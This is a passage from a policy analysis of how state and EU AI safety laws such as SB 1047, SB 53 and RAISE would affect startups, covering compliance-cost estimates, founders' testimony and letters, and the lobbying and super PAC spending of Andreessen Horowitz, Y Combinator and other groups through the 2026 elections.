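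This complicates the startup argument but does not refute the economics behind it, because a uniform rule can still burden the smallest firms most. American regulation as a whole does not appear to do so, partly because legislators have often exempted small firms. Compliance may be hardest for a company that has outgrown those exemptions but is still too small for a compliance department. A ten-person company is not in that position, but some of Andreessen Horowitz's more mature startups may be.

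The study also omits spending on outside lawyers and accountants and does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, both of which matter to new firms. Industry surveys put outside advice at only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, but a ten-person startup without a staff lawyer may well rely on it more. Data on existing firms also cannot include companies that the rules deterred people from founding.

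### Costs that remain when a law exempts small firms

The research on data protection and Section 404 measures what happens to firms that have to comply. It supports the startup argument against laws that cover small firms but provides little evidence about laws that exempt them. A startup fine-tuning Llama, for example, would have had no direct compliance costs under SB 1047.

An exemption can still create problems near its limit. Dharmapala collected about 161,000 yearly reports of public floats from 1993 to 2015 and looked for an unusual number of firms just below $75 million. He found no excess before Sarbanes-Oxley. Afterwards, there were 257 more reports between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,334 he would otherwise have expected, or about 19 percent more. He estimated that the outside audit cost firms near the threshold a net $4 million to $6 million over several years. Earlier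 research he cites found that some firms cut investment to stay below the threshold.

A developer planning to spend $105 million on training might similarly have cut its budget to $95 million to avoid SB 1047. That would be a real drawback of the threshold, but only for a company already planning one of the most expensive training runs in the world.

Firms that a law doesn't cover can also pay more, because covered firms compete with them for the same services. KU School of Business' *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation* describes research showing that audit fees rose even for companies too small to need the Section 404 audit. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* reports that fees rose 5 percent for non-profits whose auditors had become busy with Section 404 work. SB 1047's annual audits could have made independent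 testing of AI models more expensive for startups that wanted it, though far fewer companies would have needed those audits than had to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Estimates for AI laws

The best-known cost estimates for an AI law concern the EU AI Act. Like Colorado's original act, it puts duties on companies whose systems help make important decisions about people, so it can apply to small firms. In 2021, the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated for the European Commission that complying with the proposed law would cost 17 percent of total AI investment, according to DataGuidance.

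Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a release from the American think tank Center for Data Innovation, put the cost for a small or mid-sized firm with one "high-risk" system at up to €400,000. CEPS (2021) replied that its own figures were €193,000 to €330,000 to set up an entirely new quality management system (written procedures for how a company designs and checks its products), plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, which is probably where the €400,000 figure came from.

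CEPS mainly objected that a company would pay the full amount only if it made a high-risk system and didn't already have a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff had left out the cost of setting up a quality management system because most companies making AI systems already had one. That may be true of established medical device manufacturers, but it is doubtful for new startups. Mueller's figure is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for a startup with a high-risk product, but it is misleading for small AI companies in general.

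A later industry estimate is similar. The German AI Association put the annual cost at €300,000 in 2025, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. If that is right, a firm with €1 million in revenue would spend 30 percent of it on compliance. All these figures are forecasts, and the association's members have an interest in a high estimate.

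Frontier developers have much larger budgets. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo for policymakers, examines the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models, which included risk evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. It compares compliance costs with the cost of developing a cutting-edge model, assuming that compliance takes five full-time staff three months per model at San Francisco salaries.

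That staffing assumption also allows a rough estimate of what complying with SB 1047 might have cost. If each person costs an employer $400,000 a year, five people working for three months would cost $500,000, or 0.5 percent of the bill's $100 million threshold for computing costs. Outside audits, legal advice and any delay to the release would add to this, and the delay might hurt a startup more than the salaries. But even a total ten times as high would be only 5 percent of that threshold.

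Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. A $300,000 compliance cost is 0.06 percent of revenue at that level, compared with 30 percent for a firm with $1 million in revenue. Compliance would have to cost the larger firm $5 million a year to reach 1 percent. A developer with little revenue and a very large training budget, such as Reflection, would avoid those duties. American securities regulators made a similar choice in 2020, when they exempted companies with large floats but little revenue from the Section 404 audit. They had in mind biotechnology firms that spend years developing a drug before they have anything to sell.

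## What startup founders told lawmakers, for and against

Research on older laws shows what compliance cost other kinds of companies. In 2024, AI startup founders told California lawmakers how they expected SB 1047 to affect their own companies. Founders know which models their companies use and how much they can spend on training, but they have no special knowledge of how a court would interpret a bill or how Meta would respond to it. Founders on both sides also had a stake in the outcome.

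Supporters and opponents each brought a witness from a startup to the hearing on 18 June, which CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) transcribes. The opponents' witness came from a San Diego company that forecasts the weather in thousands of microclimates for farmers, wineries and other landowners. The witness said the company's model "would not be covered by this bill in all honesty", but opposed the bill because small companies customise big companies' software, so rules for powerful models "trickle down" to them. The witness added that the company might need a more powerful model one day, and could not build on someone else's if the state might shut that model down.

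Given the bill's thresholds, a small company was unlikely to grow enough to be covered. A shutdown was a realistic concern only for companies that used a model on the developer's servers.

Ari Kagan, who had founded an AI startup that helped non-profits build donation software, testified in favour of the bill on behalf of Economic Security California Action, one of its sponsors. He argued that voluntary promises put careful developers at a disadvantage against careless ones. He did not discuss what the bill would cost or save a company like his, so his testimony shows that a founder could support the bill but provides little evidence about its burden on startups.

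According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the supporters registered by then included Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, and Depict.ai, a Y Combinator company that makes software for online shops. No AI startup had registered in opposition. The opponents were nearly all trade associations, including the National Federation of Independent Business, the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association.

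The bill's supporters had been quicker to get startups onto the official list, so the list is not evidence that startups favoured the bill. Bloomberg Law had reported on 7 June that AI entrepreneurs were stepping up their efforts to stop it, and Y Combinator produced its letter three days after the hearing.

### Who signed Y Combinator's letter

The Markup counted more than 130 founders among the signers, compared with Politico's 140. ITPro reported that some of their companies were in healthcare and finance. Startups in those fields usually build on someone else's model, so most of these signers would probably have had no duties under the bill. None of the three outlets identified a signer that was training a model with anywhere near 10^26 FLOPs, which very few could have afforded to do.

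Y Combinator's Luther Lowe called the letter "grassroots". Transformer wrote that Y Combinator had organised it, and Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Lowe Fights for ‘Little Tech’ After Google Battle* (2024) described Lowe's job as including "orchestrating a California pressure campaign". These accounts are compatible, because founders may sincerely support a letter that someone else organised. Young companies can rarely afford their own lobbyists, as Bloomberg Law pointed out, so someone has to write the letter and circulate it.

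The signers' dependence on Y Combinator is a better reason for caution. Lowe said the letter came from "our community of founders", which suggests that Y Combinator had funded most of them. The total of 140 doesn't show how many still depended on it. A founder a few weeks from demo day has an obvious reason to sign a letter the accelerator sends round, while one who left the programme ten years ago and runs a profitable company has much less reason to.

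Signing within 48 hours also left the founders little time to study a long bill that legislators were amending that week. Many founders probably relied on Y Combinator's account of it, including the mistaken warning about jail. Those who believed the warning had good reason to object, but their signatures are evidence of what Y Combinator had told them as much as of how the bill would affect them.

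The number of signers also doesn't show how common the view was. By NVCA's count, more than 850 Californian AI startups raised money between January and early August 2024. Even if every signer ran a different one of these companies, the letter would represent about one in six of them, and the others may have agreed, disagreed or never seen it.

Some founders who had not signed also opposed SB 1047. Simon Bain, the chief executive of OmniIndex in San Jose, told ITPro that regulators should stop "scaremongering" about kill switches and instead deal with copyright infringement and the environmental damage AI might do. The regulation he wanted could also have been expensive for AI companies.

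### The 228 names on the veto letter

The September *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto is more informative, because it gives signers' job titles and prints messages from many of them. About 80 of its 228 entries are from people who called themselves founders or chief executives. The rest include professors, students, engineers at Google, Meta and Nvidia, staff of policy groups such as the Abundance Institute, and three people from Andreessen Horowitz. At least four people appear twice. One startup, Kindo, accounts for nine entries from six people.

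The letter's sentence about a "downstream chilling effect" is almost identical to one in Andreessen Horowitz's open letter from June, which Fortune (2024) quoted. The signers therefore endorsed the investment firm's wording, regardless of who drafted their letter.

The signers wrote their own messages, and the most useful come from founders who explained what they depended on. Nick Schifano of FastCatalog.ai wrote that his company used open-source AI for reasoning tasks. Yuriy Dybskiy of Puma.tech said open models were "the only way we can compete with large companies". Troy Astorino, a co-founder of PicnicHealth, wanted competitive open-weight models to keep a few companies from controlling AI, and thought the bill could cripple those models "even after all the amendments".

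These founders' messages are good evidence of their dependence on open models, but not of whether SB 1047 would have taken those models away. Many other messages were slogans about innovation, and about a dozen were placeholders with only the signer's name.

A few signers built models. Seven, including chief executive Robin Rombach, worked at Black Forest Labs, which trains image generators. The company had announced $31 million in seed funding in August, less than a third of what it would have had to spend on a single training run for the bill to apply. Nous Research was best known for fine-tuning open-weight models such as Llama, which the bill did not cover either.

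Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote that his company had "begun the process of moving our corporate offices" out of California because of SB 1047. His claim was more specific than investors' general predictions of an exodus. If the company did move, California lost an employer because of a bill that probably imposed no duties on that company. A bill can do this kind of damage if founders fear it, even if they have misread it, and the people who spread the misreading are then partly responsible.

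### Would a survey have settled it?

Politico's report on Y Combinator's letter mentioned a poll in which 77 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047. David Binder Research conducted it for the Center for AI Safety, which Politico describes as the bill's sponsor. The poll did not measure how common each view was among founders, and few of the respondents can have been running AI companies. The wording of the questions also matters because the sponsor had an interest in the bill, and people who hear about preventing catastrophes may answer differently from people who hear about costs to startups.

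Anyone surveying founders would have to sample from a list of companies, because founders who volunteer tend to be those who feel most strongly. They would also have to ask whether each company trains, fine-tunes, downloads or pays for its models, since an average across all of them would hide the most important differences. The questions would have to name specific bills, because a question about "AI regulation" in general would mix up SB 1047 with laws like Colorado's.

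### Notion's case for the bill

The productivity software maker Notion (2024) gave the fullest statement of support of any company that uses other developers' models. Its co-founder Simon Last wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative houses on 16 August. Notion had more than 100 million users, so it was not a typical startup, but it had the same position under the bill as a ten-person company that pays for access to a model.

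Last wrote that Notion "would not face any new burdens under SB 1047" and that he was "not concerned about indirect effects" from rules on the companies Notion worked with. The second statement contradicts Engine's prediction that startups would end up with fewer suppliers and worse terms. But it is only one customer's opinion, and a company with 100 million users can probably negotiate better terms than a new startup.

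Last mainly argued that the original developer of a model should have duties to make it safe. Notion builds on models whose training it does not control. If legislators put all the responsibility on application companies, he said, these companies would have the "unrealistic and crippling burden" of ensuring the safety of systems they had not developed. He argued that duties on developers would also let founders trust the models their products use. A disaster caused by one AI product, he said, could destroy consumers' trust in all of them.

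Midha wanted rules on misuse instead of liability for model developers, and made the Little Tech argument that this would protect startups. But most startups build applications, so they are the companies that rules on use, such as Colorado's, would be most likely to cover.

Last's argument is limited because SB 1047 would have added duties for model developers without releasing application companies from any they already had. Notion would have gained a better-tested model and perhaps some evidence that it had chosen its supplier carefully, but someone harmed by its product could still have sued the company.

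He also rejected regulating only harmful uses. Crimes committed with AI are already illegal, he wrote, and relying on those laws would be like abolishing background checks for gun buyers because murder is illegal. The comparison works for someone who wants to build a biological weapon and will ignore any law on use, but less well for an employer or a bank, which would probably change how it uses AI if the law required it.

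The letter also answered some of the opponents' criticisms. Last wrote that developers did not have to predict every possible use of a model, only to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks of mass casualties or very costly damage. He interpreted the shutdown duty as Wiener did, and he defended the computing threshold by noting that President Biden had used the same one in his executive order on AI. He did not address the possibility that Meta would stop releasing large models because of what others might do with them. He expected the bill to prevent accidents that could lead to "knee-jerk overregulation", so Notion saw a modest law in 2024 partly as a way to avoid a harsher one later.

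Notion and Puma.tech both make applications, yet their founders came to opposite conclusions, most likely because they get their models from different kinds of suppliers. Last, of Notion, referred to the AI companies that it "partners with", which suggests that Notion paid for access, and those suppliers had a strong incentive to keep selling it. Dybskiy, of Puma.tech, depended on companies that gave their models away and could stop without losing much. A founder who relies on free models can reasonably fear a law that a paying customer would hardly worry about, even if neither has to comply with it.

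### Startups that might have had to comply

The most relevant witnesses on direct costs are startups that could have trained a covered model. In a letter quoted on the campaign website's page *Support for SB 1047*, Imbue, a San Francisco company that trained its own language models, described itself as one of the few companies that might develop covered models in future and said the bill struck "an appropriate balance". The bill's sponsors also counted Magic, which was training models to write software, as a supporter.

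Imbue's support for the bill carries more weight because the company expected to bear the costs, and it weakens the claim that no young company could afford to comply. But Imbue went too far in calling itself "proof that all frontier model developers can implement robust safety practices while remaining competitive". By its own account, it had not yet trained a covered model, so it could not know what compliance would cost, and one company's safety practices cannot show that every other developer could do the same.

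A startup in this position might also see a commercial advantage in the law. If it already tests its models carefully, a legal duty forces less careful competitors to spend money on the same work. Kagan made this argument at the hearing, saying that voluntary commitments "punish responsible actors". The same duty could hurt a new developer that had not yet hired testers. Imbue's opinion is therefore weak evidence of what the next company to attempt a $100 million model would have wanted.

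### Companies that sell safety

Regulation can also create customers. SB 1047 would have created paid work for outside auditors by requiring annual audits, and developers might have bought software to test their models. Jan Alberts, who signed the veto letter, accused the bill's supporters of having "set up their own companies to benefit from it". He probably meant Gray Swan, which sells AI security tools. Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded the company, and he announced in July 2024 that he would give up his shares.

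This accusation of self-interest mirrors the one against Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and it has the same limit. A company that hopes to sell audits may exaggerate the need for them, but it also knows what testing costs. The accusation also does not fit most of the startups that supported SB 1047. Notion sells productivity software and Depict.ai sells tools for online shops, and requiring frontier developers to hire auditors would not have made either product easier to sell.

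### Founders who supported SB 53

SB 53 attracted some of the same supporters a year later. In September 2025, while the bill was awaiting Newsom's signature, Senator Scott Wiener's office published endorsements from three people in the startup world in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. One, Elicit's chief executive Andreas Stuhlmüller, said the law would provide evidence for "informed policy decisions about AI". Elicit had also registered its support for SB 1047 before the June 2024 hearing. Another, Steve Newman, a technical co-founder of eight startups, including the one whose product became Google Docs, called the bill "reasonable and well-informed".

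Darius Emrani, who runs Scorecard, a platform that helps developers test AI agents, compared SB 53 with transparency in the self-driving car industry, where he had been an engineer. He said openness had made that industry safer and could speed up the safe deployment of agents. Scorecard might gain if buyers came to expect published test results, but only indirectly, because SB 53 puts its duties on frontier developers, not on the companies that build agents with their models.

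None of the three mentioned compliance costs in the press release, but Wiener's office had chosen the quotations. They spoke about what the public would learn from the largest developers, and a founder whose company has no duties under a law can judge it on that basis. The same month, Encode (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill, sent Newsom a letter of support from 23 organisations, most of them concerned with children, privacy or social media. None was an AI company, though a company that supported the bill could write its own letter, as Notion had done the year before.

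## The campaign's funders, their investments and their allies

Most of the founders who spoke about these bills had a stake in one company, while Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator have stakes in hundreds, including at least one of the frontier developers that Wiener wanted to regulate.

### Stakes in OpenAI, xAI and much smaller firms

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence on government, counts more than 142 AI companies among Andreessen Horowitz's investments, including OpenAI and xAI. It estimates that about 40 percent of the firm's new capital in 2026 was going into AI.

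Many of the other companies are tiny by comparison. Johnston (2026) lists 18 of the firm's most notorious investments in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for the Midas Project, another critical watchdog. One of them, Doublespeed, received $1 million in October 2025. It runs thousands of fake social media accounts that pass off AI-generated advertising as posts by real people. Doublespeed would have no duties under a law on training frontier models, but a law on deceptive uses of AI could put it out of business.

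Andreessen Horowitz therefore could have both gained and lost from SB 1047. The bill would have imposed costs on two of its holdings, OpenAI and xAI, if they trained covered models. If the bill had also protected them from new competitors, as Midha claimed, it would have raised the value of those two holdings and hurt other companies in the portfolio. Outsiders would need to know the size of each stake to tell which effect would have been larger.

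Marc Andreessen also sits on Meta's board, and directors have a legal duty to act in their company's interests. Meta had more to lose than almost anyone from rules on releasing open-weight models. When Andreessen's firm defended open models for the sake of startups, it was also defending the business strategy of a company he helps oversee. His seat doesn't show that Meta had any part in the firm's campaign.

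Y Combinator's main connection to a frontier AI developer is with OpenAI. Sam Altman was Y Combinator's president when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and Transformer reported in 2024 that Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz both owned stakes in the company. Y Combinator, which spoke for founders against SB 1047, therefore had a stake in a company that would probably have had to comply with the bill.

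### What the two firms spent on lobbying

Andreessen Horowitz spent $950,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.8 million in 2024, according to *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* (Alamalhodaei, 2025). The Revolving Door Project puts the total for 2023 to 2025 at $6.24 million, which leaves about $3.5 million for 2025. The firm spent another $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026. These sums also paid for lobbying on cryptocurrency, defence and other matters, so they are an upper limit on what the firm spent on federal AI lobbying.

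Andreessen Horowitz spends a lot on lobbying for a venture capital firm. By August 2025 it had spent $1.49 million that year, slightly more than the trade body NVCA and twelve times as much as Sequoia Capital. The largest technology companies spend far more. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025 and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.1 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The Agenda's complaint that startups lobby less than incumbents may still be true of startups themselves, but Andreessen Horowitz, their best-known investor, spent rather more over the full year than OpenAI, which spent nearly $3 million.

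In California, Andreessen Horowitz paid one lobbying company $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to work against SB 1047, and has paid the same company $360,000 since 2025, the Revolving Door Project reports. The later work included opposing SB 53 and two bills on uses of AI: AB 1018, on automated decisions about people, and AB 1064, on chatbots for children. In 2024, Midha had asked lawmakers to regulate misuse instead of models. A firm can support rules on use in general and still object to particular bills, but opposing these two makes it harder to believe that Andreessen Horowitz only wanted the rules moved from models to uses.

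Y Combinator relied more on organising founders. Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024) reports that Lowe went through the list of Y Combinator companies and asked those that SB 1047 might affect to contact an Assembly committee. In late July 2024 he invited every AI founder living in Wiener's district to an event at Y Combinator's headquarters. More than 100 founders came, and Lowe circulated a memo in Sacramento describing most of them as Wiener's constituents who ran startups "directly impacted by the proposed legislation". Given the bill's thresholds, this could have been true of very few of the startups, unless he meant indirect effects.

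The accelerator also has a political committee, Little Tech PAC. According to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the committee gave $113,000 to candidates and other committees between January and mid-July 2026, nearly all of it in July. The recipients came from both parties and included Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat also supported by Public First, the main funding network for stricter AI rules.

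### Did large companies want the rules to keep rivals out?

If frontier laws were an attempt at regulatory capture, the leading developers should have supported them. Their public positions allow a rough test of this claim. The table leaves out the views of trade associations.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Paid lobbyists to oppose it | Lobbied before the bill was narrowed |
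| Y Combinator | Opposed | No known position | No known position |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | No known position | No known position |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once signed | No known position |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for changes, then welcomed the signed law | Lobbied before the bill was narrowed, then supported the signed law |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Endorsed | Supported the signed law |
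| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, was in favour | No known position | No known position |

SB 1047 fits the theory badly. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the federal government should make the rules for frontier models. Anthropic told Newsom that month that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped well short of endorsing it. Transformer found no Big Tech company that publicly supported the bill. It also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Big Tech companies all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did, though members do not always share a trade group's view. The clearest support from the head of a frontier developer came from Musk, who posted that California "should probably pass" the bill. His company, xAI, was about a year old and still trying to catch up with the others.

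A defender of the theory could answer that large companies wanted a different barrier. In May 2023, Altman suggested to Congress that the government license the most powerful models, and a licence could keep newcomers out much more effectively than a testing requirement. Andreessen Horowitz had some reason to be suspicious of that proposal. But SB 1047 did not require a licence, and Altman's company, OpenAI, opposed the bill.

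The companies were friendlier to the later laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic both backed some frontier rules in 2026. Regulatory capture is one possible explanation. A simpler one is that SB 53 and RAISE require much less than SB 1047 would have, and the leading developers already did much of what they require, such as publishing a safety plan. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so these laws would also do little to hold back small competitors. They could still hurt a large rival that had spent less on safety, which might give a company like Anthropic some advantage over its nearest competitors.

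Large companies influenced the rules, but mostly by weakening them. The Revolving Door Project writes that New York narrowed RAISE significantly after lobbying by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and others. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz all objected to state AI laws because a patchwork would make compliance difficult. Andreessen Horowitz, the leading investor in Little Tech, therefore agreed with two of the largest developers on this issue.

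### Leading the Future and its donors

The alliance became formal in August 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz helped found Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a third arm, Build American AI, as a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

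Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. The Revolving Door Project lists another $50 million from their firm, but Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on federal filings, shows that this was the two founders' own money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them, according to HR NEWS. Other donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. A network with the same main investors as the Little Tech agenda thus got much of its money from an executive of the best-known frontier developer.

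The two investors also funded causes other than AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the investors' contributions over the election cycle at $116 million and wrote that most of it went to Republicans. The total probably includes gifts from their firm, which gave $47.5 million to the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. If so, more than four-fifths of the money went to Fairshake and Leading the Future, which both support candidates from either party. Engadget also reports that the firm and its founders gave $12 million to President Trump's super PAC.

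Groups in the network sometimes disagreed. Build American AI supported Illinois's SB 315, a bill similar to RAISE, but the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz also backs, criticised it. The Revolving Door Project quotes a journalist's view that the firm was trying "to hedge its bets".

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent more than $8 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) that the group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

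Its advertisements mostly attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from the company's employees, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Lonsdale, one of the donors behind the advertisements, had co-founded Palantir. Transformer's account of the attacks does not mention the cost of RAISE to startups.

Outside groups spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him. Groups that favour stricter AI rules spent over $19 million, including more than $13 million from a committee in the Public First network. Another $3.3 million came from a committee funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive who has invested in Anthropic, and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers and people with links to effective altruism. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39 percent, with most votes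 counted.

The effect of either side's money is unclear. Lasher was the favourite from the start, with the support of the retiring congressman and Governor Hochul, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent on the day before the vote. The rise could reflect publicity from the attacks on him, the money spent in his favour or a good campaign. Lasher was not an ally of the industry either. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres and said in his victory speech that he would take no instructions from the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat.

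### The November elections

After the New York primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest sum spent on such a race was $4.8 million, which two committees linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

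Leading the Future spent at least $54 million in the cycle, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won when NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* appeared, with two races still undecided. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its support.

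The candidates the network supported did not always agree with it. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI regulation. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, the California bill the investors had helped to defeat two years earlier, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. So did Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI law.

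Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees, and Conway said in October that he would not donate to it again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million. It has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

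### Money on the other side

The supporters of stricter rules also have commercial interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and the company has given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First. Sledge notes that Anthropic forbids the use of its gifts on elections, but a group that receives money for its other work may have more left over for campaigns. Anthropic also spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1.2 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day*.

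Some of the opposition to Leading the Future came from groups other than a rival developer. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that began in June 2026, spent more than $1 million against two congressional candidates, a Democrat and a Republican, who both lost.

Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment.

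### Self-interest and the truth of the argument

Dave Karpf, who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, thinks Andreessen Horowitz's investments fully explain its agenda. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024), Karpf calls the firm "an investment portfolio" whose partners want little regulation of whatever they happen to own. In his view, they oppose Big Tech only when it competes with their startups, and are happy for it to buy those startups.

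Mike Masnick puts more weight on access to power. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), he writes that the Little Tech label "always rang hollow" because Andreessen sits on Meta's board. He quotes a July 2024 podcast in which Horowitz complained that President Biden and the head of the securities regulator would not meet the two founders, while Trump had just had a three-hour dinner with them.

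The same podcast contains some evidence that the founders believed what they said about startups. Horowitz mocked White House officials for thinking that "only a few companies will be able to field big models", and said they had apparently never heard of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Distillation is a reason to expect more competition, but it does not help the case against SB 1047, because it makes good models cheaper to train and the bill already excluded models trained cheaply from scratch.

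The obvious reply to Karpf is that venture capitalists make money when their startups succeed, so they would also fight a law that really threatened those companies. On Karpf's account, Andreessen Horowitz would oppose such a law, but also a harmless one that lowered its returns. We therefore can't tell from the firm's opposition which kind of law SB 1047 would have been.

Y Combinator has a better answer to the charge that Little Tech is a disguise for Big Tech. Before Lowe joined it in 2023, he spent years at the review site Yelp accusing Google of favouring its own results. Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy* (2023) describes him as best known for attacking Google as a monopoly. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two of the government's leading antitrust officials, attended his event on SB 1047. Lowe told Bloomberg that the largest companies had long misrepresented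 Little Tech. He also wanted startups to have "four or five willing acquirers" instead of one, which would suit both founders and Y Combinator.

The funders' interests and past records do not determine whether their claims are true. Andreessen Horowitz owned shares in OpenAI, and one of its founders sat on Meta's board, but it correctly pointed out that the July text of SB 1047 set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Y Combinator had a policy chief who had fought Google for years, but its letter was wrong about the risk of jail under the bill.

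## How later state laws exempted smaller developers

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 without mentioning startups. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it did not account for whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and he wanted any law to be based on better evidence of how AI was likely to develop.

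Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had attacked the bill for covering too many companies, but Newsom's argument, taken literally, was for a law that covered more of them. He came closest to the investors' case when he warned about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and complained that the bill set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, though neither remark was about company size.

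Some later accounts of the veto attributed reasons to Newsom that he had not stated. The law firm Mintz (2025) lists "a coverage of startups for liability" among the concerns behind it. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Newsom thought the bill could burden the state's leading AI companies, which his veto message at most implies. He had received many letters about small business and may have privately agreed with them, but the message is not evidence that he did.

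Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating, and he convened a group of academics to advise on what a law should look like.

### The working group's warning about company size

Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. The California Governor's Office (2025) released their final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended that developers report serious incidents and disclose how they manage risk, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also stressed the value of independent evaluation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that these ideas mostly matched those in the bill Newsom had just vetoed, except that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability.

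The working group was wary of exempting companies because they are small, and called thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable" in a passage quoted in the September 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It argued that a small company can build an influential and risky model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It also argued that a size threshold might cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The group wanted lawmakers to be able to update their thresholds or replace them with different measures.

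SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs. The compute threshold keeps those duties from applying to large companies in other industries. The revenue test, however, could exempt a company like Reflection, which may soon train a model above the compute threshold while earning very little. DeepSeek is a poor example of this gap, because the base model for R1 fell far below the compute threshold and SB 53 would not have covered it at any level of revenue.

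*Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's Office, 2025) quotes the group's three leaders as saying that the law moves the state towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. They did not treat its revenue threshold as a reason to oppose it.

### What SB 53 asks of smaller developers

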